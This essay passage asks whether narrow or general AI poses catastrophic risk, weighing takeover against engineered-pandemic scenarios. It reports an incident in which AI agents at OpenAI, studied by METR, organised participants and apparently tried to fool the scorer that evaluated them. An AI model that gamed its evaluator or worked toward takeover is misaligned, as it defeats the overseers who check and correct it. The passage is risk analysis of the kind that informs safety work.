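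The claim that only general systems threaten humanity is most convincing when the threat is a takeover. A system attempting one would face opponents who could cut its power, change their passwords, arrest its helpers or do something nobody had thought of. It would need to anticipate many kinds of response and keep itself running afterwards. A program with a single skill would fail once people responded in ways that skill didn't cover. Even a highly skilled program has limits within its own game, since no chess program can win with only a king. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* draws a similar lesson from chess programs, that "superintelligence is not omnipotence".

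The argument is less convincing for extinction. A disease that spreads from person to person needs no further planning after its release, so a narrow program that helped to design one could contribute to a global catastrophe that it could never have planned. People would still have to want this and have the skill to make the disease, and killing everyone is far harder than killing many. The novice trial is some evidence that language models did not remove the practical obstacles for beginners in 2025, but it did not test how much a specialised design program could help an expert.

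A system can also have broad abilities without thinking like a person. The agents at OpenAI could write software, do research, persuade one another and organise hundreds of participants. But they also got in each other's way, made confident predictions that turned out to be wrong, and did not find a general way to fool the scorer in the period METR studied. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calls the incident "a major warning shot" that might be the last. The agents' conduct suggests that people should expect more attempts of this kind. It is weaker evidence about how much damage the agents would be willing to do, and METR's investigation did not cover whether they would have done something more harmful in other circumstances.

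The argument from narrow machines therefore holds for accidents, misuse, and limited harm by systems acting on their own, because the harm is the same whether or not the system has human-like insight. For a catastrophe that people cause with a narrow tool, the argument shows that the tool need not think like a person, but not that existing tools are capable enough. The argument is much weaker for a takeover, which would probably require abilities close to or beyond those of AGI. Estimating how soon a takeover could happen therefore still requires estimating how hard AGI is to build.
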